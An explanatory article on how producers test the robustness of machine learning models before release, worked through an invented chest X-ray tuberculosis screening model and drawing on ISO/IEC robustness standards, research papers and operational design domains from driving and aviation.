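# How producers measure the robustness of a machine learning model before deployment

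## What a producer has to find out before release

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. The producer, also called the provider, developer or manufacturer in laws and standards, is the organisation that develops and releases the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Before release, the producer has to find out whether the model will keep working when its inputs differ from the development data. This property, called robustness, is the ability to keep a named aspect of performance within a stated tolerance under named changes to the inputs.

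Most producers test the finished model on data they kept out of training. A good score shows that the model performs well on similar data, but the inputs it receives after release may be different.

### Training, validation and test data

A producer usually divides its labelled examples into training, validation and test data. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) until the outputs match the labels in the training data. The producer then uses the validation data to choose between candidate models and settings. Finally, it uses the test data to estimate how often the chosen model errs on examples that weren't used to train or choose it.

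ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), defines the three sets in much this way. The report covers the robustness of neural networks, the family of models that includes most image classifiers. It separately defines "validation" as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A producer can therefore use validation data without validating the system in this second sense.

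### The chest X-ray example and its metrics

The running example from here on is a model that flags suspected tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and all its figures are invented. The test set has 1,000 images, one per patient, and 200 of the patients (20%) have tuberculosis. The model flags 180 of those 200 and misses 20. Of the 800 patients without tuberculosis, it clears 760 and wrongly flags 40.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 760 of 800, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%.

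Accuracy is the least informative of these, because it depends on the mix of patients. A program that never flags anybody would score 80% on this test set. At a screening site where only 2% of visitors have tuberculosis, the same program would score 98%, while the real model, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would score 94.9%. Accuracy also counts a missed infectious patient and a needless follow-up as one error each. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object to this equal weighting of examples and failures, and point out that a system with 99% accuracy can still have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%.

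The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the producer picks the threshold above which the software flags the image. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The example model's released threshold corresponds to one point on its curve, with 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarms. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the disease. It is 1 when the ordering is perfect and 0.5 when the ordering is no better than chance.

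The AUC does not depend on the threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing models but awkward for judging robustness, because the hospital uses one fixed threshold. If a new X-ray machine lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but sensitivity at the fixed threshold falls.

### How far a test score reaches

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what it takes to get from a test score to a statement about future cases. The score itself is the empirical error, an average over the $n$ test examples:

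$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ a measure of error, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The producer wants to know the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average over the whole population behind the test set. The average error on the test set can be read as an estimate of $R(f)$ if the test data are independent of the model, the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there are enough of them. A distribution here means how often each kind of input occurs, and with which label.

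The size condition is easy to check. With 200 ill patients, the example's sensitivity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. If the model's sensitivity is 88% on 200 ill patients at a second hospital, the producer has no good evidence that anything changed.

Keeping a model independent of its test data is difficult. As Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, practitioners rarely use a test set only once. They test the model, adjust it in response to the result and test again, so the test data gradually become training data, often without anyone noticing until new samples arrive. This reuse appears to invalidate the statistical guarantee, but according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the inference still holds under some dependence, with wider error bounds that make larger test sets necessary.

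Even if all three conditions hold, the expected error $R(f)$ is an average over the distribution that produced the test set. To apply it to the hospital, the producer must also assume that future inputs there will come from the same distribution, and this is the assumption that most often fails.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, shows how much the source of the test data can matter. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out examples from the same sources as its training data, but 0.912 when the researchers held out entire datasets, so that the test prompts came from a source absent from training. This means that, given one harmless and one malicious prompt, the classifier ranked the harmless one as more suspicious in about 88 of every 1,000 pairs, up from 3. The two tests used slightly different pools of prompts,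 so some of the gap may have other causes, but the drop fits the fact that a classifier can exploit patterns peculiar to a dataset, which held-out examples from that dataset also contain.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that the average can mislead because a model may err mostly on inputs that are rare in the test set but common in use. In the X-ray example, poor results on patients with old lung scars would barely change the average if the test set included only ten of them, but would dominate the results at a clinic for retired miners. The paper also discusses selective labels, where the correct answer is recorded only for people whom an earlier decision picked out. Tuberculosis data could easily have this defect. If only patients whom a doctor already suspected of having the disease got a laboratory test, the labelled images would cover only those patients, while the model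 would be used on everyone.

### What the producer can and cannot see

The producer is best placed to investigate all this. It has the weights, so it can calculate how a small change in any pixel affects the output. The strongest searches for failures and the formal proofs both use this calculation. The producer also has the training data and can check which hospitals, machines and age groups the data cover. And it knows how the software crops and rescales an image, why it set the threshold where it did, which candidate models it discarded and what was wrong with them.

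An outsider lacks most of this. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who has only the model's outputs on a test set and cannot rule out that the set was part of the training data. It shows mathematically that this evaluator can assess the model accurately only if the inputs concentrate on a small number of distinct cases. Questions to a transit agency's chatbot come close, because so many customers ask what a monthly pass costs. Chest X-rays do not, since no two images are identical, so an outside evaluator of the example model needs fresh images or more access to the model than a list of outputs. The producer can look up whether an image was in the training set, but it loses part of this advantage if it starts from another company's base model, because it may not know what data that model was trained on.

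A producer cannot see the real inputs before release. The deployer will have them but seldom has the weights or the training data, and it may get no warning when something goes wrong. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) identifies acquisition shifts, meaning differences in how the images are produced, as the kind of shift that affects performance most directly, and notes that models then fail silently. The X-ray software, for example, would still print a score for every patient in the same format as before.

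### The sequence of an assessment

Before release, a producer does not know what inputs a model will receive, so it tests the model on specified inputs instead. It first states the conditions of use, the changes that inputs may undergo, and how much loss of performance it will tolerate. It then builds test data containing those changes, runs the tests, decides whether the model passes, and documents the result.

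The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, places these steps in a system's life cycle. The draft is dated 8 December 2025, and its wording may still change. Its life-cycle clause lists seven main stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. Most of the work before release falls in the first three. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, covers a shorter part of the life cycle in more detail. Its framework comes from the French research programme Confiance.ai and deals with tests that apply perturbations (specified changes such as noise or blur) to existing test data.

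At the start, the producer writes down the boundary conditions, which are the inputs, users and circumstances for which the model is meant to work. For the X-ray model, these might be frontal images of adults from digital machines. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such a statement as part of the performance claim. That seems right, because "90% sensitivity" means little unless the reader knows which patients it applies to.

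The producer derives the changes to test from the conditions of use. ISO's draft recommends working top-down at this stage, from the domain of use to its parts. In a clinic, for example, the parts include the machine, the operator and the patient, so the changes to test might include wrong exposure, a tilted detector and a patient who breathed in too little. The producer should describe the type, variability and intensity of each change and justify the choice. During development, the producer also works bottom-up, adding changes found in the data.

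The list soon gets too long to test in full. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), written about language models in medicine, offers a way to set priorities. It splits the gap between performance in deployment, $R_{\mathcal D}$, and performance on the benchmark, $R_{\mathcal B}$, into contributions from the separate assumptions behind the benchmark:

$$R_{\mathcal D}(f)-R_{\mathcal B}(f)=\sum_a \Gamma_a$$

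Each $\Gamma_a$ is the part of the gap due to one assumption $a$, such as "the machines are the same". The sum is approximate because the size of each part depends on the order in which the producer drops the assumptions. It is good enough for ranking them, and an assumption whose part is large under several different orderings is worth testing first.

The producer next needs to set a tolerance. Awadid and Robert make it a prerequisite that the requirement pair a maximum deviation in the model's behaviour with a stated intensity of perturbation. For the X-ray model, the requirement could be that sensitivity falls by at most three percentage points under noise of a given strength. ISO's draft also requires justified thresholds at inception, but it lets a producer that has set none do so during development, in light of a baseline evaluation. This is practical, but it leaves the producer some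 room to fit the tolerance to the model.

For the test data, the producer describes the ranges, categories, missing values and noise it expects. It also keeps the test sets independent of the training data in content, not only in file names. The ISO draft calls for testing each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. A model may perform well on an underexposed image and on a tilted one, but fail on an image that is both.

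ISO's 2021 technical report sorts the available tests into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets as conditions change and compare it with a threshold. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a domain. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, for example in a field trial at a clinic. Each family covers part of robustness, and in practice producers combine them.

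Under the decision rule in Awadid and Robert, a model meets the requirement if the difference between its normal and perturbed behaviour is within the tolerance. If the difference is far beyond the tolerance, the tester stops and reports. If it is slightly beyond, the tester can lower the intensity of the perturbation until the difference fits. Say the X-ray model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 86% at the required noise level, and to 87% at half that level. The producer has then learned what the model withstands, but the model has still failed the original requirement, and a report that gives only the second figure would leave out that failure. The framework does not define "slightly" numerically. The programme applied the framework to weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial control, but the results are confidential, so there is no public evidence of how reliable its verdicts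 are in use.

Producers tell deployers what they found through documentation. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Verification of the learned model* that it should give potential users enough information to determine whether the model suits their application, and should clearly identify the model's assumptions and limitations. Producers have often fallen short of this. Rostamzadeh and colleagues observed in 2021 that most model cards, the short fact sheets that accompany released models, mainly reported ordinary held-out results.

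The life-cycle clause of ISO's draft also covers deployment and operation. Moving a network to the deployer's hardware can change its numerical precision, so the producer has to check that the network still meets the thresholds there. Once the model is in operation, somebody has to regularly collect representative data and test the model against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. For the X-ray model, the hospital holds those data, so the producer needs to arrange access to them before the first patient is scanned.

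## What it means for a model to be robust

ISO publishes the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the 2025 draft of the third part, ISO/IEC calls an AI system robust if it can keep up its performance "under any circumstances". For a model that detects tuberculosis, those circumstances would include a blank image and an X-ray of a knee, where no model could find the disease. Every model would therefore fail a test based on this definition, so the test could not help a producer decide which one to release. The definition also does not specify which measure of performance to use, or whether a model that falls from 90% to 89.9% has kept up its performance.

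The drafters seem to intend a general goal, since they immediately split it into several narrower properties. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) makes the definition testable by adding a stated set of changes to the input and a permitted loss of performance. The stated changes can only stand in for unforeseen ones, but they let a producer compare models.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

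Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, work this idea out in full. They treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, for instance the X-ray model's sensitivity. The modifier is whatever changes, for instance the exposure of the image. The modifier domain is the range of changes under consideration (the intended domain, by contrast, is a set of inputs). The tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, the target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if

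$$d_T\bigl(T,\;T|_{do(M=m)}\bigr)\le \alpha_T \quad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

where $D_M$ is the modifier domain, $\alpha_T$ the tolerance and $d_T$ a measure of distance between two values of the target. The expression $do(M=m)$ means that somebody sets the modifier to the value $m$, instead of waiting for that value to turn up.

A model may miss more patients on the underexposed images in a hospital's archive for reasons other than exposure. Most of those images might have come from portable machines at the bedsides of very sick patients, whose lungs would look different at any exposure. To measure the effect of exposure, the producer has to change the exposure and keep the patients the same, for example by simulating a lower exposure on every test image.

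The words "for all" make this a worst-case notion. If sensitivity collapses at an exposure 25% below normal, a claim of robustness to reductions of up to 30% is false, even if hardly any machines run at that setting. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability and so can give a reassuring estimate when a disastrous scenario is unlikely.

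As written, the formula also counts a large improvement as a failure, because distance ignores whether performance rose or fell. Producers care about losses, so they can replace the distance with the performance drop (normal performance minus changed performance).

Besides performance, Freiesleben and Grote discuss single predictions, and the explanations that some software attaches to them, as targets. The modifier can be anything earlier in the model's development, such as the choice of training algorithm. Before release, though, producers usually focus on how performance responds to different inputs.

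### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, builds on this account and organises it around two questions that a producer can ask about any robustness claim.

"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to hold, which depends on which errors do the most harm. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, hiding some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one, so nearly everything it lets through should be harmless. A shop that uses software to detect shoplifters may accept false alerts as long as the software catches most of the thieves. Tuberculosis screening is more like shoplifter detection, so sensitivity matters a lot.

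To answer "robustness to what", a producer has to name the changes the model must withstand. "Dissimilar inputs" is too vague an answer, because a model may cope well with X-rays from a new hospital and fail completely on images of another kind. Tamponi and colleagues narrow the answer by looking at the use case, the data and the type of model. Freiesleben and Grote mention an example in which considering the use case would have led to the right test. A model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

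To show how much robustness tests can differ, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, researchers trained networks on tissue images from the Cancer Genome Atlas, tested them on images from Aachen, and ran six kinds of adversarial attack (searches for small changes that make a model err), each at three strengths. They measured the AUC before and after the attacks, and the share of attacks that succeeded. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and compared the AUC on held-out Shenzhen images with the AUC on an American collection. They tested the effect of a change in population but ran no attacks.

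Neither result can replace the other, because a model that resists all six attacks may still do badly on American patients. The comparison is weaker evidence that the two applications need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues argue that tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray model mainly faces differences between populations, but somebody could tamper with an X-ray too. The American labels also record features associated with tuberculosis, whereas the Shenzhen labels record confirmed disease, so a fall in AUC between the two would reflect both a change of patients and a change in what the label means.

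### A complete claim for the X-ray model

With all the parts filled in, a robustness claim for the example model could read as follows (the figures are invented):

> For frontal chest X-rays of adults from digital machines, lowering the exposure by any amount up to 30% reduces sensitivity at the released threshold from 90% to no lower than 87%, and specificity from 95% to no lower than 93%.

The opening words give the boundary conditions. The targets are sensitivity and specificity, both at the threshold the hospital will use, and each has its own tolerance. The modifier is exposure, and its domain is a reduction of 0% to 30%.

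This claim is specific enough to be proved false. On the test set, three points of sensitivity correspond to six of the 200 ill patients. The producer simulates several exposures on all 1,000 images and counts the ill patients the model misses at each one. The model misses 20 at normal exposure. If it misses 24 when exposure is reduced by 10% and 27 when it is reduced by 30%, sensitivity has dropped by 2 and then by 3.5 points, and the claim is false. If the model passes at every tested exposure, the results support the claim at those exposures, but the values in between remain untested. The results don't show how the model performs with tilted detectors or another country's patients, which would each need a separate claim.

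### Neighbouring properties

Accuracy measures how well a model performs, while robustness concerns how much that performance changes. A second X-ray model might have a sensitivity of 84% at normal exposure and 83% at the lowest. It would be more robust to changes in exposure than the first model, whose sensitivity fell from 90% to 86.5%, but it would find fewer of the ill patients at both exposures. A producer choosing between the two needs to know each model's sensitivity and how much it changes.

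Generalisation usually means performing well on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote consider it necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because it covers only performance in an unchanging environment. Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" for performance in changed environments, which is closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that this term does not specify which distributions the model should generalise to, or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

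Reliability is broader than robustness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of an ISO/IEC series, follows a quality model for AI systems in which robustness is one component of reliability. X-ray software that crashes every Monday is unreliable, even if its scores hold up well at low exposure.

Security concerns deliberate harm, including harm unrelated to robustness, such as the theft of patient images. It leaves out most of what a robustness test covers, such as errors caused by a badly set machine. Security and robustness overlap in adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Tamponi and colleagues note that the AI Act names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together in one article.

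Performance by subgroup is harder to separate from robustness. In its 2025 draft, ISO/IEC treats a comparison of performance with and without some feature of the input as performance analysis, but as a robustness assessment when the aim is to see how the system responds to an unwanted condition. By this criterion, a performance gap between men and women is not in itself a robustness failure. But the draft also gives the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of male and female speakers. It counts using that recogniser on a group that is 80% male as a robustness concern, because overall performance may change.

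The same thing can happen to the X-ray model. Suppose its sensitivity is 94% for men and 86% for women, and half the ill patients in the test set are women, which gives the overall 90%. At a clinic where women make up 80% of the ill patients, sensitivity is 0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 86 = 87.6%. That is 2.4 percentage points lower, although the model performs the same as before on each sex. A subgroup gap is therefore also useful in a robustness assessment, because producers can use it to predict how a change in the mix of patients will affect overall sensitivity.

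### Four behaviours a producer can specify

Performance is an average, so a producer may want to specify more precisely how the output should respond to a change. The ISO/IEC draft offers four kinds of specification for this.

Stability means that the output stays the same under a given perturbation. If the X-ray model flags a patient, it should still do so when the image is rotated by two degrees. For software that classifies text, the draft suggests swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to a social media post, and checking that the classification does not change. A producer can test whether the output is stable over a fixed range of changes, or measure how large the range can get before the output changes.

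Sensitivity here means how far the output moves when the input changes, not the share of ill patients whom a model flags. The specification limits that movement. For example, the X-ray score might have to stay within 0.05 of its original value when exposure falls by a tenth. A limit can also apply in only one direction. If a tester adds a positive phrase to a product review, a sentiment model should not become much less confident that the review is positive.

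Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model that owed its good results to confounding information such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. A saliency map, which is a heat map of influential pixels, could reveal this to a radiologist. According to the draft, such an analysis holds for only one input at a time and depends on a subjective reading. Freiesleben and Grote also report a finding that saliency maps can stay much the same when the model changes. This kind of robustness is a bad sign, because a map that hardly depends on the model cannot explain much about it.

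Reachability applies to agents, systems whose outputs affect their own next inputs. The specification names a set of states, and the test checks whether the agent can get into them. For a delivery robot, the states might be positions at the top of a staircase. A small steering error changes the next camera image, which may cause a larger error, so the tester must examine whole sequences of actions. Sampling can easily miss a rare sequence that ends on the stairs, so the draft advises against statistical methods unless the space of outputs is small and the tester can run enough sequences. The X-ray model scores each image separately, so reachability does not apply to it.

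### Cases that strain the definition

Noise, blur and low exposure don't change the output of the program that never flags anybody, so its performance drop is zero on every metric. The ISO/IEC draft counts a system as robust if the drop is below the threshold, so the program passes. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a score that divides accuracy under perturbation by accuracy on clean data. The program scores 1 (80% divided by 80%), while the real model scores only 0.96 if noise lowers its accuracy from 94% to 90%.

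Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is relative to a model's initial performance, so analysing it makes sense only for a model that already generalises well. This seems right, because a robustness result without a baseline could come from a useless model. The claim above therefore includes the starting figures of 90% and 95%.

The constant program also appears in a mathematical result in Hornischer (2026), *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, about the demand that a model's behaviour be stable within one fixed distance $\epsilon$ of every realistic input. Suppose any realistic image $s_1$ can be turned gradually into any other, $s_n$, through a series of realistic images $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, each less than $\epsilon$ from the one before. If the X-ray model meets the demand and flags $s_1$, it must also flag $s_2$, then $s_3$, and so on up to $s_n$. The model therefore flags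 either every realistic image or none.

The argument fails if a gap wider than $\epsilon$ separates the images of ill people from those of healthy people. Such a gap is doubtful for tuberculosis, since early disease can be very faint. Without one, any useful model has a decision boundary near which a tiny change in the image can change the answer.

Hornischer shows that the demand becomes too weak if each input needs only some stable distance around it, however small. A typical neural network that reports a stop sign whenever its score exceeds 0.9 meets this weaker demand regardless of how it was trained. He finds a probabilistic version more promising, where the behaviour has to persist on most nearby inputs. The claim for the X-ray model avoids the problem by limiting the drop in sensitivity over a whole test set, so the answer may change for a few patients near the boundary.

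A different difficulty arises when the change to the input ought to change the output. If an editor digitally removes the only lesion from an X-ray, a model that still flags the image is at fault. Its output is stable, but it has ignored the one change that mattered. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) discuss this kind of failure as excessive invariance. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of Part 2 draws the distinction needed here: stability is not responding to a change that is noise, and sensitivity is responding to a change that is informative. (The corresponding note in the 2023 standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. This contradicts the definition directly above it and looks like a slip.)

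The four-part definition can handle this case only if the producer specifies the target carefully. If the target is the model's output, the modifier domain must contain only changes that preserve the correct answer. If the target is performance, a changed answer can count as correct once somebody has updated the label. Automated tests usually copy the label from the original image, so they count a correct changed answer as an error. Strong blur is an intermediate case because it may erase a small lesion from the image while the patient is still ill. The old label is then still true, but nothing in the image supports it. The best response is probably abstention, which means withholding the prediction and passing the case to a person.

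Finally, whether a model counts as robust can depend on the metric. Suppose a new detector lowers the X-ray model's scores, so that the model finds 160 of the 200 ill patients instead of 180 and clears 780 of the 800 others instead of 760. Accuracy stays at 94%, so a producer who tests only accuracy will report perfect robustness, even though sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80% and the number of missed patients has doubled. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more generally that measuring robustness through task metrics such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. Even a producer who rejects that argument has good reason to name the metric in the claim and to choose it by the errors that do the most harm.

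### Whether a relative notion is too easy to satisfy

If robustness always depends on a chosen target, modifier, domain and tolerance, a producer can choose them so that its model is sure to pass. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of modifier domain "up to the user". The producer of the X-ray model could test only a 1% reduction in exposure, allow the AUC to fall by ten points, and still advertise the model as robust. Tamponi and colleagues see a real danger of arbitrary choices when the rules are general.

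An absolute notion of robustness would not prevent this, because no model could satisfy it. Freiesleben and Grote conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results, that any given model will perform worse under some conditions of use. Every honest claim of robustness therefore has limits, and the producer can only choose whether to state them. If the producer states them, others can object. For example, a radiographer who knows that exposure varies by 20% between the machines in her hospital can see that a test at 1% is of no use to her. She could not tell this from a brochure that only calls the model robust.

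This reply is sound, but it depends on the producer publishing the whole claim and on someone with the radiographer's knowledge reading it before the hospital buys the software, which may not happen. The ISO/IEC draft requires the organisation to define and record the intended domain, and to state whether the test concerns unusual inputs inside that domain or conditions outside it. Neither this requirement nor a threshold fixed in advance stops a producer from choosing an easy range of changes at the start. Someone who knows the conditions of use, and who does not profit if the model passes, needs a say in that choice.

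## The conditions under which a model is meant to work

Anyone disputing a producer's choice of tests first has to know what the producer built the model for. The boundary conditions describe this, and the inputs they allow make up the intended domain. For the X-ray model, "frontal images of adults from digital machines" is a start, but it isn't specific enough to test against because it doesn't specify how dark an image may be or whether images from a portable bedside machine count.

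### Writing the conditions down

In its draft standard, ISO describes a domain as a set of bounded attributes. An attribute is a property that varies from one input to the next, and its bound is either a numerical range or a list of permitted categories. The producer of the X-ray model might choose these five, which are invented like all its figures:

| Attribute | Permitted values | Number of values |
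|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 18–39, 40–59, 60–74, 75 and over | 4 |
| Exposure, relative to normal | low (70–90%), normal (90–110%), high (110–130%) | 3 |
| Detector | models A, B, C and D | 4 |
| Patient's sex | female, male | 2 |
| Machine | fixed, portable | 2 |

Age and exposure vary continuously, so the producer has cut them into bands for testing.

An attribute is only useful if people can check it. Exposure is a better attribute than "adequate image quality", because a technician can read the exposure from the image file, whereas two radiographers may disagree about whether the same image is adequate. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes a similar problem in automated driving, where definitions are often so ambiguous that it is hard to confirm whether a dataset contains the conditions they name.

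Some limits also depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. In radiography, a heavy patient needs a higher exposure than a slim one, so a single permitted exposure range for all patients will admit some images that are too dark to read.

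The statement then lists the excluded cases. For the X-ray model, these might be children, side views, phone photographs of old X-ray film, and patients who have had part of a lung removed. If the statement doesn't mention such patients, the hospital can't tell whether the producer tested the model on them, chose to exclude them or never thought of them.

The producer must also write down its assumptions about users and equipment. It may assume that a radiographer asks the patient to breathe in fully, that the hospital calibrates its detectors every year, and that a doctor looks at every flagged image. The model's performance or its safety in use depends on these conditions, though none of them is a property of a single image. The software can enforce some conditions at run time, for instance by rejecting an image if its file gives the patient's age as under 18. A producer could hardly write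 such a list for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no fixed use.

### From roads to aircraft

Developers of automated vehicles call the stated conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from SAE J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The ODD distinguishes the two highest levels of automation in J3016. A Level 4 vehicle can operate without a human driver only inside its ODD, while a Level 5 vehicle has no such limit.

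The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) gives a full list of attributes, which J3016 does not. It sorts them into three groups: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) uses the same groups and adds rules for the format of the statement. If two producers describe rain under the same heading and in the same units, a buyer can compare their vehicles.

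Aviation has also adopted the term operational design domain (ODD). In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the trained model. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that this constituent is the main difference between such a system and traditional software. EASA separates the two domains because engineers already record operating conditions for the whole system, but in less detail than they need to choose training data. The applicant therefore defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them to the corresponding parameters of the operational domain.

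For the X-ray model, the system-level condition might be "adults at a screening clinic or on a ward". The ages, exposures and detectors in the table would make it more specific. Tracing the system-level condition to the table could reveal a gap, such as a fifth detector model that the wards use but the table omits.

The two industries also describe their domains differently. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) contrasts the scenarios used in automated driving with its own approach, which sets out the dimensions of the parameters and sorts the data into categories. A scenario might be driving at night in the rain, which Christensen and colleagues translate into a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and precipitation above zero. The data-centric approach seems to suit the X-ray model better, because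 the model processes one image at a time.

The newest version of EASA's guidance is Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still listed the document as a proposal in September, so Issue 02, from March 2024, remains the latest final version.

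### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain (ODD) early in development. Christensen and colleagues argue that this works when everyone understands the environment, but that experts struggle to define some interactions beforehand, such as those involving the weather. Their method derives the ODD from recorded operating conditions.

Each recorded condition inside the domain becomes an anchor point $x_i$, described by a few numbers such as speed and altitude. The method places a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$ around each anchor, equal to 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 with distance. It then combines all $N$ functions into one score for any new condition $x$:

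$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The condition counts as inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$. If a condition scores 0.6 for one neighbouring anchor, 0.5 for another and 0 for the rest, then $\alpha(x)=1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition is inside the domain, although neither score alone reaches the threshold. The developer sets the threshold using held-out records from inside the domain, after deciding how often the method may wrongly exclude such a record.

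The method can also use records of conditions known to lie outside the domain. If one of these records scores above a fixed limit, set below $\zeta$, the algorithm shrinks the bell that contributes most to the score and checks again, until every outside record is below the limit. The resulting domain can follow the data more closely than a list of separate ranges. For example, if the data contain only slim patients at low exposure and heavy patients at high exposure, separate ranges for weight and exposure would also include heavy patients at low exposure.

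Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic benchmarks and one real aviation case. It requires continuous parameters, so the X-ray producer would have to handle the detector, the machine and the patient's sex in some other way. A more basic limit is that the method shows where there are data, not where the model works or where the deployer needs it. An age group missing from the data would probably be left out of the derived domain even if the clinic treats many patients of that age. The method therefore seems most useful as a check on a domain written by experts, because a disagreement between the two shows the producer where to collect more data or reconsider a limit.

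### A domain is not a distribution

The method merges nearly identical records before it builds the bells. It counts how many it merged, but the count doesn't affect the domain's shape, so a condition that occurred once belongs to the domain as fully as one that occurred a thousand times.

This is the general difference between a domain and a distribution. A domain settles which inputs the producer allows, and a distribution describes how often each of them occurs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses both to define a model's probability of failure, which is the expected error $R(f)$ written as a sum over inputs:

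$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible inputs, which the ODD describes. The term $\mathbf 1_f(x)$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. The domain determines which inputs appear in the sum, and the distribution determines the weight of each. An allowed but rare input, such as one from the handful of patients with old lung scars, has almost no weight.

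Suppose that every image meets the boundary conditions, but none of the 1,000 test images for the X-ray model came from detector D. The 90% sensitivity then applies only to detectors A, B and C. If a clinic scans a third of its ill patients with detector D, and the model finds only 60% of those, its overall sensitivity there is $\tfrac23\times90\%+\tfrac13\times60\%=80\%$.

Training data can also include cases outside the intended domain. For example, it may contain thousands of children's X-rays from a public collection, and the model may even do well on them, but children are still outside the domain if the producer excluded them.

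In Pai's example, a safety requirement depends on an assumption about frequency. An aircraft braking system has to recognise no-entry signs while the plane taxis. The safety analysis allows 4 failures in 10,000 flights from missed signs, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming, among other things, an average of two signs per flight. At an airport with many more signs, the calculation would be wrong even if every sign were well inside the domain. Pai treats a careful description of the input probabilities as a key requirement when defining an ODD. For the X-ray model, this would mean adding to the table how often the producer expects each value to occur.

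### In-domain and out-of-domain robustness

ISO's draft distinguishes in-domain from out-of-domain robustness. The first concerns unusual conditions that can occur within the intended domain, including outliers and rare events, and the second concerns conditions that typically occur outside it.

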